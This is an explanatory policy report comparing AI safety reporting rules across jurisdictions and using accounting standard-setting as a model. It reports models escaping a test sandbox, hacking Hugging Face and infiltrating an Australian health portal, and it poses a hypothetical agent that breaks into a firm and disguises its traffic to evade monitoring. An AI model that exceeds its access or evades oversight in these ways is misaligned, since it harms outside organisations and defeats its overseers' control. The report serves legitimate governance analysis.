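# International standard-setting bodies for AI safety reporting and disclosure

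## What AI safety reports contain and what a standard-setter does

In AI safety reporting, companies that build advanced AI models tell outsiders which dangers they have looked for, what they found and what has gone wrong. It mostly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Laws define this group by training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model), revenue or both. Developers began this reporting voluntarily. The European Union, California and New York have since written parts of it into law, each in its own terms, which raises the question of whether one international body could write common rules.

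Most AI safety reporting consists of three kinds of document. A safety framework sets out a company's policy, a model report covers a single model, and an incident report covers a single event.

### The documents

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a danger threshold. The first frameworks appeared in 2023, and *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counted twelve developers that had published one. Most frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, advanced hacking, and models that act on their own, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The research institute GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), describes these voluntary frameworks as a foundation for the later California, New York and EU rules.

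On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote with the requirements of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the Code of Practice that spells out duties under the EU's AI Act in mind (OpenAI, 2026). The framework covers cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation, such as election interference; and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses.

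OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for every category except manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory. A model in the top cyber tier could, for example, find unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. If the risk remaining after safeguards is higher than OpenAI considers acceptable, it does not release the model until further protections lower that risk. OpenAI makes this judgement itself, based on test results and a "holistic" reading of the other evidence.

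A threshold can matter well before anyone is sure that a model has crossed it. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. (It was applying its Preparedness Framework, an older policy that it keeps alongside the new one and that may define catastrophic risk differently. So even a single company can have two frameworks with two sets of definitions.)

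A model report describes one model's safety tests, their results and the safeguards around the model. Similar reports go by different names, and developers often call them system cards. OpenAI uses the name "Safety and Security Model Report" and notes that California's act calls the same document a "transparency report". OpenAI also publishes details in a system card.

In its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, assessed whether the model had crossed a threshold it calls AI R&D-4, which concerns the automation of AI research. For a model past that threshold, Anthropic's framework required a written case that identified the main risks of the model pursuing goals its makers did not intend and explained how the company had reduced them. Anthropic (2026) determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that ruling this out with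 confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models of this strength. Readers who saw only the verdict would have thought Anthropic was more certain than it was. A reporting standard could settle whether developers must disclose their doubts along with their verdicts.

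An incident report is a notice to an authority, or to the public, that an AI system caused or nearly caused serious harm. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) divides the duty to report into four elements: an addressee (who must receive the report), a trigger (which harm sets off the duty), a timeframe, and a consequence for not reporting. A duty that lacks any one of these is weak. The EU's Code, for example, sets a timeframe of 2 to 15 days depending on severity, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026).

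OpenAI's account of a July 2026 incident shows what such a notice can contain. OpenAI models under test broke out of an offline environment, connected to the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. In its public account, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and took it as evidence that capable agents can get around technical controls and work together through unapproved channels. It promised more isolated test environments. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company later asked the state to amend its law to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for such conduct. The request suggests that OpenAI thinks the present law covers such events poorly, though a company may also favour a rule because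 it already has the systems it would require.

### Who reads the reports, and how much they see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists users, policymakers, investors and insurers among those who need to know whether an AI company's promised safeguards exist. An insurer needs this information to decide whether to cover a business that relies on the company's model, and a legislator needs it to decide whether the model calls for a new law.

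The legislator's problem has had the most influence on the rules so far. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in bad policy if they act early but leave people exposed if they wait. California's act (SB 53) is an attempt to resolve this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so they design their own risk management and disclose the basis for it, and public bodies verify their claims. The state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives the reports, gives a simpler reason for the act on its web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient.

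Disclosure means making safety information public, while reporting also includes confidential reports to an authority. California's act requires both. A developer must publish its framework, with redactions where necessary. A large developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its own models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, according to the clause on Cal OES's page. Incident reports go to the same office through a confidential portal, and the public sees at most a filtered account of them. When the office reports to the legislature and the governor, it must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the text of the act on Counsel Stack.

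There are decent reasons to keep some details out of public reports. A full description of how a model defeated a security control would help anyone trying to defeat it again. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details are legitimately confidential, and add that outsiders often need an expert to interpret them anyway. They conclude that publication alone cannot earn a developer well-founded trust, and that someone independent has to examine the material the public cannot see. Anyone writing a common reporting standard will therefore have to decide which audience sees each item.

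Public documents change, and readers may not notice. Anthropic put five versions of its framework into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026, the last of which was version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). One revision altered the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic announced that change on its website, but Zhu found that developers often do not identify what they have changed. He traced 710 instances of commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions and compared the changes with the developers' own changelogs, marked-up copies and announcements. Under a strict test, the developers' accounts did not identify 64% of the material changes. Under a lenient test, which also accepts an account that mentions only the general class of commitment, the figure was 30%.

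In financial reporting, materiality is the test of whether a fact is important enough that a company must report it. OpenAI promises to publish a changelog with reasons within 30 days of any material update to its framework, but it currently decides for itself which updates are material. A shared standard could define the word for everyone.

### Laws, regulations and standards

A law is an act that a legislature passes, and it binds everyone within its scope. A regulation is a more detailed rule that a public agency makes under a power that a law gives it. SB 53 is a law. It also allows the Office of Emergency Services to adopt regulations that designate federal rules on incident reporting, provided those rules are about as strict as California's or stricter. (EU usage muddles this a little. The AI Act is officially a "Regulation", but in the terms used here it is a law.)

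A standard is a written set of requirements for common use, and it binds nobody until a law, contract or regulator requires it. ISO and IEC, the two big international standards organisations, define a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" (quoted in Roberts and Ziosi, *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*). Fort (2024) explains in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* that a standard can become binding once policymakers refer to it in regulation. Roberts and Ziosi call this practice widespread and say it appeals to governments because a regulator gets the expertise of a specialist body without having to write the technical detail again.

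For example, to require developers to report a serious incident within a fixed number of days, someone first has to write the rule, which means choosing the number and defining "serious". Then someone has to adopt it. A firm can do so voluntarily or because a contract demands it, and a jurisdiction can do so by endorsement, which is a decision to give an outside standard legal effect, whole or with changes. Next, someone has to check that developers comply. An independent check of whether a report is accurate and meets the standard is called assurance, and an audit is the familiar form of it. Without assurance, companies go on "checking their own homework", as Brundage and colleagues put it. Finally, someone has to punish developers that break the rule.

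A standard-setter writes and revises standards but does not enforce them. Agencies and courts would still punish firms, so it matters less that a global body could not. For example, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. According to the Los Angeles Times, Bonta sued under a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices and is challenging how OpenAI tested its models. A standard-setter could not bring such a case, and even perfect safety reports might not have protected OpenAI from it. A standard-setter is most vulnerable at the adoption stage, because a standard has no effect if no firm uses it and no jurisdiction endorses it.

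### One body, with regulators in it or over it

Under the proposal, one global body would write the reporting rules for frontier AI developers everywhere, with national regulators taking part but none of them in charge. Regulators could join the body itself, drafting and voting on standards, or they could sit on an oversight board, a group of public authorities that supervises a private standard-setter without writing its standards. In either case, the body would follow due process, a fixed sequence of research, public draft, comment and vote. The result might well be a common core, a minimum set of disclosures that every jurisdiction requires and can add to. The closest precedent is in accounting, where a private board writes financial-reporting rules that many countries adopt. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form their own standards body without government oversight, according to The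 Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

Because no participant is in command of the drafting, a regulator that loses an argument over the wording cannot veto the text. It can only decline to endorse the text or endorse it with changes. A government therefore has most of its power in this arrangement after the drafting is over.

A treaty organisation would put governments in charge from the start. In GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, states would found the organisation and use it to agree on standards and certify each state's regulation, with import bans as a possible sanction against jurisdictions that fail certification. If each country wrote its own rules instead, every government would keep full control, but a developer operating worldwide would have to satisfy each country's rules separately.

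The treaty route has some political support. On 21 September 2026, 22 leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa, asked UN members to explore an institution that could set AI standards and enable verification. The United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, were not listed as signatories, nor were Britain and France, according to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

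Whether a standard-setter would do better depends partly on whether firms would accept its rules. OpenAI already writes one framework for two legal systems, which suggests some interest in a single format. But *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* points out that the California and New York laws leave developers significant discretion over what goes into reports on internal use, and a detailed standard would reduce that discretion.

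Disagreement about what safety covers can also make common rules harder to establish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that only a minority of frameworks cover unlawful discrimination at scale or child sexual exploitation. Governments also choose what to cover. California's definition of catastrophic risk, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), excludes lawful activity of the US federal government, an exception that other countries have no obvious reason to copy. In Roberts and Ziosi's interviews with 50 AI standards experts, adoption and value-laden issues were among the main difficulties raised. The experts were discussing established standards bodies with strong reputations, and a new body would not have that reputation at first.

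## The reporting duties developers face now

Common rules would be easier to write if the existing ones were more alike, though that is only part of the difficulty. The American state laws are similar because New York and Illinois based theirs on California's. The EU requires many of the same documents, but developers send more of them to a regulator and publish fewer. The rules differ most on what kinds of events developers must report.

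### The American state laws

California's SB 53 applies to any company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations (100 trillion trillion), counting those used for later fine-tuning. Such a company is a frontier developer, and a large one if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Most of the duties fall on large developers.

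The act covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also contribute to the incident by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. If a model committed ten thousand separate small frauds, they would fall outside the definition however large the total loss, because no single incident would reach either threshold.

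A large developer's published framework has to cover ten topics, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of using a model inside the company. When the developer releases a model, it has to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. An existing system card can serve as this report. The act does not prescribe which tests to run or how to present the results, so two developers could both comply with documents that are too different to compare usefully.

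Developers also have to follow the frameworks they publish. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and the same goes for one that fails to report an incident or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. This gives a company some reason to promise little, since a vague commitment is harder to break. (Smaller frontier developers have to report incidents too, but the penalty clause covers only the large ones.)

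New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it requires the same frameworks and model reports as California's act and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. But developers have only 72 hours to report an incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California.

The text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* differs from California's law in some smaller ways. Developers report to an office within the Department of Financial Services. Unlike California's office, it must agree to any schedule other than quarterly for a developer's reports on internal use. New York can also fine a repeat offender up to $3 million, and requires large developers to file their ownership details and pay a share of the office's costs.

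The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third state law on "the same core regulatory template". Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which neither of the other two states requires, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. They must also report incidents within 72 hours to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York has the same deadline.

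### The EU, South Korea and China

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A company can therefore be required to submit safety reports to the EU but not to California.

The Act is binding but fairly general. The detail is in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted its Safety and Security chapter as independent experts. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. A company that does not sign the Code must still meet the Act's requirements and show in some other way that it does.

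Signatories assess the same four kinds of risk that OpenAI's framework covers. Before putting a model on the market, they must send the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, a model report that covers the model's characteristics and how the company assessed and reduced the risks, as the Dutch organisation ALLAI (2025) explains. They publish only summaries of the framework and the model report, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. In California, companies publish the model report on their websites, and the regulator gets no fuller version.

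The Code's incident rules are also more demanding. Developers must check media reports, research papers and incident databases for possible incidents, and give users and other companies a clear way to report them, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). In California, the deadline runs from when a developer discovers an incident, and the act does not specify how hard it has to look. The EU deadline depends on the harm. Developers must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within 2 days and a serious cybersecurity breach within 5, according to the law firm BCLP, and the longest deadline is 15 days.

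Latham & Watkins, another law firm, lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves open, which gives developers some leeway. Developers may worry that a report will count against them. The European Commission has stated that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, act legal doubts whether this principle will hold in practice.

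The maximum fines are much larger in the EU than in California. The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company just over California's $500 million revenue threshold, the state's maximum fine for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, resembles the American laws only in part. Its safety duties start at 10^26 operations, as California's do, but the model must also meet further tests. The developer has to identify, assess and reduce risks over the model's life, run a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The act sets no fixed number of days for reporting an incident, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000.

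China has no single counterpart to these laws. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require companies that offer services to the public that could sway opinion to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. Political content is among the main concerns there, but it does not appear in the American definitions. Separate cybersecurity rules, in force since November 2025, require any network operator to report a serious incident within four hours, or within one hour if the network is critical infrastructure.

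| Regime | Who is covered | Which risks | What is published | What goes to an authority | Incident deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Models above 10^25 operations, by presumption | Weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Summaries of framework and model report, where necessary | Framework, full model report, incident reports | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
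| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Catastrophic risk | Framework and model report | Summaries of internal-use risk, incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | As California, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | As California | As California | As California, plus ownership details | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million |
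| Illinois SB 315 | As California | As California | As California, plus a redacted audit report | As New York, plus the redacted audit report | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Models from 10^26 operations that meet further tests | Safety risks over the model's life | Notice to users that a product uses AI | Results of risk management | None fixed | 30 million won |
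| China, several rules | Public generative AI services; network operators | Content, public opinion, network security | Labels on AI-generated content | Security assessment, algorithm filing, network incidents | 1 to 4 hours for serious network incidents | Set by the Cybersecurity Law and other laws |

### An agent breaks into another company

Suppose that a large developer is running an AI agent inside the company. Without anyone's instruction, the agent breaks into a logistics firm's systems and copies customer records. Nobody is hurt, and the clean-up costs the firm $2 million. The developer learns of the break-in at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, which is day 0. It sells the same model in the EU and has signed the Code. (Suppose also that the Illinois duty to report incidents has begun by then. The act gives 2028 as the start for frameworks and audits but sets no separate date for incident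 reports.)

The developer probably does not have to file a report in California. The act requires reports of four kinds of "critical safety incidents". Two of them, unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control over a model, count only if they lead to death or bodily injury. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk, but the $2 million in this case is far below the $1 billion threshold.

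The remaining kind of incident is deception. A developer must report when its own model uses deceptive techniques against it to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit deception. If the agent in the example used a stolen password and left a clear trail in the developer's logs, it broke into a company without deceiving its developer, and the act does not require anyone to tell the state. New York and Illinois define the four kinds of incident in the same way, so their much shorter deadlines make no difference here.

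Suppose the agent also disguised its traffic to evade the developer's monitoring, and the developer accepts that this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer must then report to New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March, and to California by Tuesday 16 March. If the agent had put lives in imminent danger, for example by tampering with a hospital's drug-dosing records, the developer would have to alert a suitable public authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

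The deception matters much less in the EU, where the break-in would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach in either version and have to be reported by Saturday 6 March. The Code requires an update every four weeks, so a developer that filed on that day and resolved the incident on 20 April would also have to submit an update by 3 April. Its final report would be due by 19 June, 60 days after the incident was resolved.

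| Regime | Break-in alone | Break-in with deception of the developer | Recipient | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Probably due by 6 March (day 5) | The same | AI Office | Timeline, harm, affected parties, chain of events, the model's part in it, corrective action, root cause |
| California | Probably not due | 16 March (day 15), if catastrophic risk is materially higher | Office of Emergency Services | Date, why the event qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use |
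| New York | Probably not due | 4 March (day 3), on the same condition | Office in the Department of Financial Services | As California |
| Illinois | Probably not due | 4 March (day 3), on the same condition | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Date, why the event qualifies, short description |
| South Korea | No fixed day | No fixed day | Ministry of Science and ICT, through the results of risk management | No set incident form in the act |
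| China | Within 4 hours if the incident is serious | The same | Cyberspace authorities | Time, type and severity, harm, measures taken |

China's rules require the fastest reporting of the six, but they place the duty on the operator of the affected network, which in this example is the logistics firm. The developer would have to report only if the agent's escape was also a serious incident on its own network.

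OpenAI's July 2026 attack on Hugging Face raises a further difficulty because its models were being tested at the time. California's exception covers an evaluation designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour. A hacking test is designed to elicit hacking, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the exception applies when a model also deceives its developer during one. This may be part of why OpenAI wants the state to cover training and evaluation explicitly, and it may also help explain why California's attorney general sued under a law on unfair business practices.

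A November 2026 Carnegie study by Ziosi et al. supports this view. It finds that risks that had been hypothetical became documented in the year after SB 53 passed. For example, models exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. The act can miss such events when nobody is hurt. The study concludes that California still has to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and to strengthen the supply of people and organisations able to evaluate models.

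The study generally treats the act as a good first step that has already inspired New York and Illinois, and it focuses more on how to implement the act than on its results. It lists basic choices that remain open, such as which companies to cover, how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort the incident information they receive. Some contributors have since moved to organisations the study concerns. One writer is now at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group is at OpenAI. The public could not yet check the act's record, because the state's first anonymised summary of incidents is not due before 1 January 2027.

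### The Medicare portal and Australia's plan

A real case like this example occurred in Australia in 2026, when an OpenAI agent infiltrated an Australian Government health website, including the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service Portal. The government called the incident unacceptable and OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. The law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes the government's Rapid Review but gives no dates for the access, OpenAI's discovery of it or its notice to the government, so it is unclear from this account which of the deadlines above OpenAI would have met.

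A developer could meet every American deadline without anyone telling the country whose systems its agent had entered. This gap matters at least as much as the missing dates. If OpenAI had owed California a report and filed it on time, the act would have allowed the state to pass it to its own legislature, governor and agencies and to the US federal government, but the act does not list foreign governments as recipients. New York's office may share reports with "other governmental entities", which might include the Australian government, but it is not required to.

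On 10 November 2026, the day it released the review's recommendations, the Australian government announced that it would legislate on frontier AI. Companies operating in Australia would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation of their models, notify the government of incidents "rapidly", publish safety frameworks and respond to updated standards. A new regulator would enforce these duties, with technical help from the Australian AI Safety Institute.

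The announcement came without a draft law. Piper Alderman lists the questions still open, including who counts as a frontier company, what counts as an incident, how fast "rapidly" is and how large the penalties will be. However, the government has accepted all 18 recommendations of the Rapid Review, which give some idea of what the law may require. One is to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of misaligned behaviour (roughly, a model acting against its developer's intentions) and of cyber incidents involving agents. On a plain reading, that would cover the example above without anyone having to show a risk of 50 deaths.

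The review also recommends exploring protections for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. Australia already has "limited use" protections in other areas, which restrict authorities' use of volunteered information in enforcement against the company that provided it. In October, a parliamentary committee recommended extending them to frontier AI companies, but the November announcement left them out. California's act exempts incident reports from public-records requests but contains no comparable limit on their use in enforcement. When deciding how candid to be in its first notice, a company would probably care more about such a limit than about the form's layout.

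### Bills in the US Congress

A federal law could replace much of the state template, and the leading candidate is the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Developers of the largest models would have to publish some information on each model and have a plan for severe risks. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, they would also have to report safety incidents and let independent organisations check their work. An under secretary in the Commerce Department would license the reviewers, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development work in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", a power that none of the three state acts grants.

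Trahan's office told Saxena that the original version of the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that by late November Trahan was reworking the bill to override only state laws less strict than the federal one, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The new version would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to build their successors. It would unify American rules less than the original, because any state could still pass stricter laws.

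Other proposals are at an earlier stage. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports that a group of senators wants disclosure duties for certain AI companies, enforced by the Federal Trade Commission. In November, House Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of their SAFE AI bill.

Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, and some Republicans support frontier safety rules. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) notes that President Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain. A standard-setter starting work in 2027 would probably have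 to plan for several sets of American rules.

### What a common template could and could not fix

One way to sort these differences is to ask which would disappear if a developer filed the longest form everywhere by the earliest deadline. Those are differences of form rather than substance, and a common template could remove them.

The EU's incident report already contains nearly everything that the three states require, so a single form for all of them would need only a few extra lines, such as whether the incident involved internal use and why it qualifies under each law. A first notice within two days would also meet the ordinary deadlines in the EU and all three states. Only life-threatening emergencies and China's rules for network operators require faster notice. Early notices contain mistakes, but the states accept amended reports and the EU expects updates. Model reports could also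 share a layout, with one set of risk summaries in the machine-readable format that Illinois calls for.

No form can settle whether the break-in at the logistics firm is reportable in California, because that depends on the act's definition of an incident. The developer could file a report anyway, to be safe, but a cautious lawyer could well advise against it. California exempts reports of critical safety incidents from public-records requests, and a voluntary report of a lesser event might not qualify.

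Several other differences are equally hard to reconcile. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations exceeds the EU's compute threshold but not California's. The EU treats violations of fundamental rights as reportable harm, while the American definitions cover deaths, injuries, property damage and loss of control. Developers also give the EU a full model report that the public does not see. Publishing the whole report to satisfy every jurisdiction might reveal security details that the EU's arrangement keeps confidential.

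A standard-setter could still propose a common trigger, such as any unauthorised entry by an AI agent into an outside organisation's systems. California's legislature would have to amend the act to adopt it. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year to some of the act's definitions, including that of a frontier developer, taking international standards into account. That review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

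## How the international accounting standard-setter works

The closest working model for a global AI reporting body is the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), a private board in London that writes rules for company accounts. It cannot force any company to follow them, but more than 140 jurisdictions require its standards, according to the IFRS Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The foundation, a not-for-profit corporation, is the board's parent and also runs a sister board for sustainability reporting.

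Governments have no vote on the text of accounting standards, but they have forced changes more than once, so the board is less independent in practice than its rules suggest.

### The board, the trustees and the Monitoring Board

Under the IFRS Foundation's *Constitution* (2021), the board normally has 14 members. Four come from each of Asia-Oceania, Europe and the Americas, one comes from Africa, and one can come from any region. They include auditors, academics, former regulators, and people who prepare or use company accounts. Each member has one vote and commits by contract to act in the public interest rather than represent a country.

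Full-time members must also leave their employers, with no secondment or right to return, and give up any position whose financial incentives might cast doubt on their independence. An AI body with a similar rule would probably have to ask engineers from frontier developers to give up their shares as well as their jobs. Since these developers hold most of the technical expertise, the body might struggle to find enough candidates.

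Twenty-two trustees oversee the board. They appoint its members, approve its budget, raise its money and check that it follows its own procedures. The constitution excludes them from technical matters, and they can discuss the board's agenda but not decide it. A trustee who dislikes a new standard can therefore ask whether the board consulted properly, but cannot challenge the decision itself.

The Monitoring Board, a group of public authorities, oversees the trustees. It dates from 2009, according to the financial news service Mondo Visione. At the end of 2025 it had seats for the European Commission, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), China's finance ministry, and financial regulators from Japan, Britain, Brazil and South Korea. IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, had two more. Accountancy Age's *IASCF constitution review proposals published* reports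 that the original plan aimed to increase public accountability without harming the independence of standard-setting.

The Monitoring Board approves every trustee. It can call the trustees or the IASB's chair to a meeting and refer an issue to the foundation for prompt attention, but it cannot write, amend or veto a standard. A regulator that wants different accounting rules is thus two steps from the text, because it approves the people who appoint the people who vote. (It does have some blocking power over appointments. The Monitoring Board decides by consensus, so one unhappy authority could in principle hold up a new trustee.)

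Regulators also influence the system through leaders who have worked as regulators, though these leaders don't take instructions from any government. Sam Woods, whose term as IASB chair began on 1 October 2026, was a deputy governor of the Bank of England, as Nuthall reports in an accountancy magazine. Steven Maijoor, who takes over as chair of the trustees in January 2027, heads supervision at the Dutch central bank.

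### From agenda to annual accounts

The IASB consults the public on its agenda every five years. For a major project, it normally publishes a discussion paper. For every project, it must publish an exposure draft, which is a full draft of the proposed standard, and invite comments. It debates the comments in public meetings. Issuing a standard takes nine votes on a board of 14, or eight on a board of 13 or fewer. Members who vote against a standard can publish their dissent with it.

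IFRS 20, a standard for businesses whose prices a regulator controls, took an unusually long time to get through these steps. Suppose a water company spends £10 million on storm repairs in 2029, and its regulator lets it recover the money through higher bills in 2030. If the accounts leave out that right, the company looks £10 million poorer in 2029 than it is, and its 2030 profits look better than they should. IFRS 20 requires the company to record in 2029 both the right to charge more, as an asset, and the matching income.

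The board took up the problem in December 2008 and published an exposure draft in July 2009. It could not settle whether a right to charge future customers more counts as an asset, and it stopped work in 2010. It resumed in 2012, issued a stopgap standard in January 2014 and a discussion paper that September, and published a second exposure draft in January 2021. The board then debated the replies for more than four years. Before the final vote, a committee of trustees considered correspondence about the project and confirmed that the board had followed due process.

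The board issued the standard on 26 May 2026. It applies to reporting years that begin on or after 1 January 2029 (Pavia Dimech, 2026, *What Rate-Regulated Businesses Need To Know*). Most companies will therefore publish their first full-year accounts under it in 2030, more than 21 years after the project began. Even then, a company will have to use it only if its jurisdiction requires it, because the IFRS Foundation leaves that decision to national authorities.

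Some projects move faster. The board's last chair counted around 20 major projects completed since the 2022 agenda consultation. But even the ordinary pace would be awkward for AI. The IASB usually allows at least 120 days for comments on an exposure draft. Anthropic went through five versions of its framework in 134 days, so a standard-setter on the IASB's timetable could open a consultation on one version and close it four versions later.

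An AI standard-setter could shorten the comment period, as the IASB can if three-quarters of the trustees agree. It could also put the parts that change fastest, such as lists of tests, into annexes with a quicker procedure, and keep the full procedure for definitions and deadlines. Either choice would give critics less time to find mistakes, and people outside the large companies would probably have the least time to spare.

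### Who pays for the standards

The IASB's income in 2025 was £28.3 million. Jurisdictions contributed 48% of it, and another 43% was earned revenue, mostly from licensing the foundation's intellectual property. The remaining 9% came from companies, accounting firms and other sources. The board spent £29.6 million, about £1.3 million more than its income.

The IFRS Foundation (2025) reported in November 2025 that just over a quarter of the jurisdictions that require the standards help fund them. This is a common problem with public goods. A finance ministry can adopt the standards without paying, and its own contribution makes little difference to whether the board survives.

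The IFRS Foundation ranks funding as its greatest risk. In August 2026, it announced a five-year plan to seek money from every jurisdiction that adopts its standards and from the market participants that benefit from them, and to earn more from licensing (IFRS Foundation, 2026). In the meantime, the board may draw on its reserves.

The board will also have fewer members. The foundation had already cut it from 16 members to 14, as Accounting Today reported, and the trustees now expect 10 from 2028. Under the present rule, a board of 10 would need eight votes to issue a standard, so three dissenters could block one. The IFRS Foundation (2026) has proposed requiring a simple majority plus one, which would be seven votes out of 10. Comments closed on 16 November. The trustees acknowledge that smaller boards will probably include people from fewer jurisdictions, but argue that advisory groups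 can partly make up for this.

Bloomberg Law's *SEC Chair Threatens Global Companies’ Accounting Flexibility* reports fears that the standard-setter's voluntary funders, including large accounting firms, could sway its standards. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes the American rules, gets its money from fees that federal law imposes on listed companies. This protects it from donor influence, but Congress has threatened its budget over new rules on disclosing income tax.

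An AI body would probably be easier to fund than the IASB, whose annual cost is small compared with the $500 million in revenue above which California treats a developer as large. But there are only a few frontier developers, and if they paid voluntarily, losing one could leave the body short of money. A compulsory levy would prevent a developer from withdrawing its money over a rule it disliked, but a government would have to pass a law to collect it.

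### Why countries adopt the standards, and what others do

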